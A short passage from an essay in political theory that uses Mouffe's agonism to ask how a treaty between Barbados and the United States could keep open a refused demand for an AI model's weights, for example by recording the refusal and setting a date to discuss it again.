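Mouffe's theory is less helpful in explaining why the losers should remain loyal to the institutions that defeated them. In a democracy they can hope to win the next election, but no such election exists between Barbados and the United States. A treaty could still keep a defeated demand open for discussion. For example, a treaty that guaranteed every clinic affordable consultations could also record that health ministries had asked for the model's weights and been refused, and set a date for discussing the weights again.
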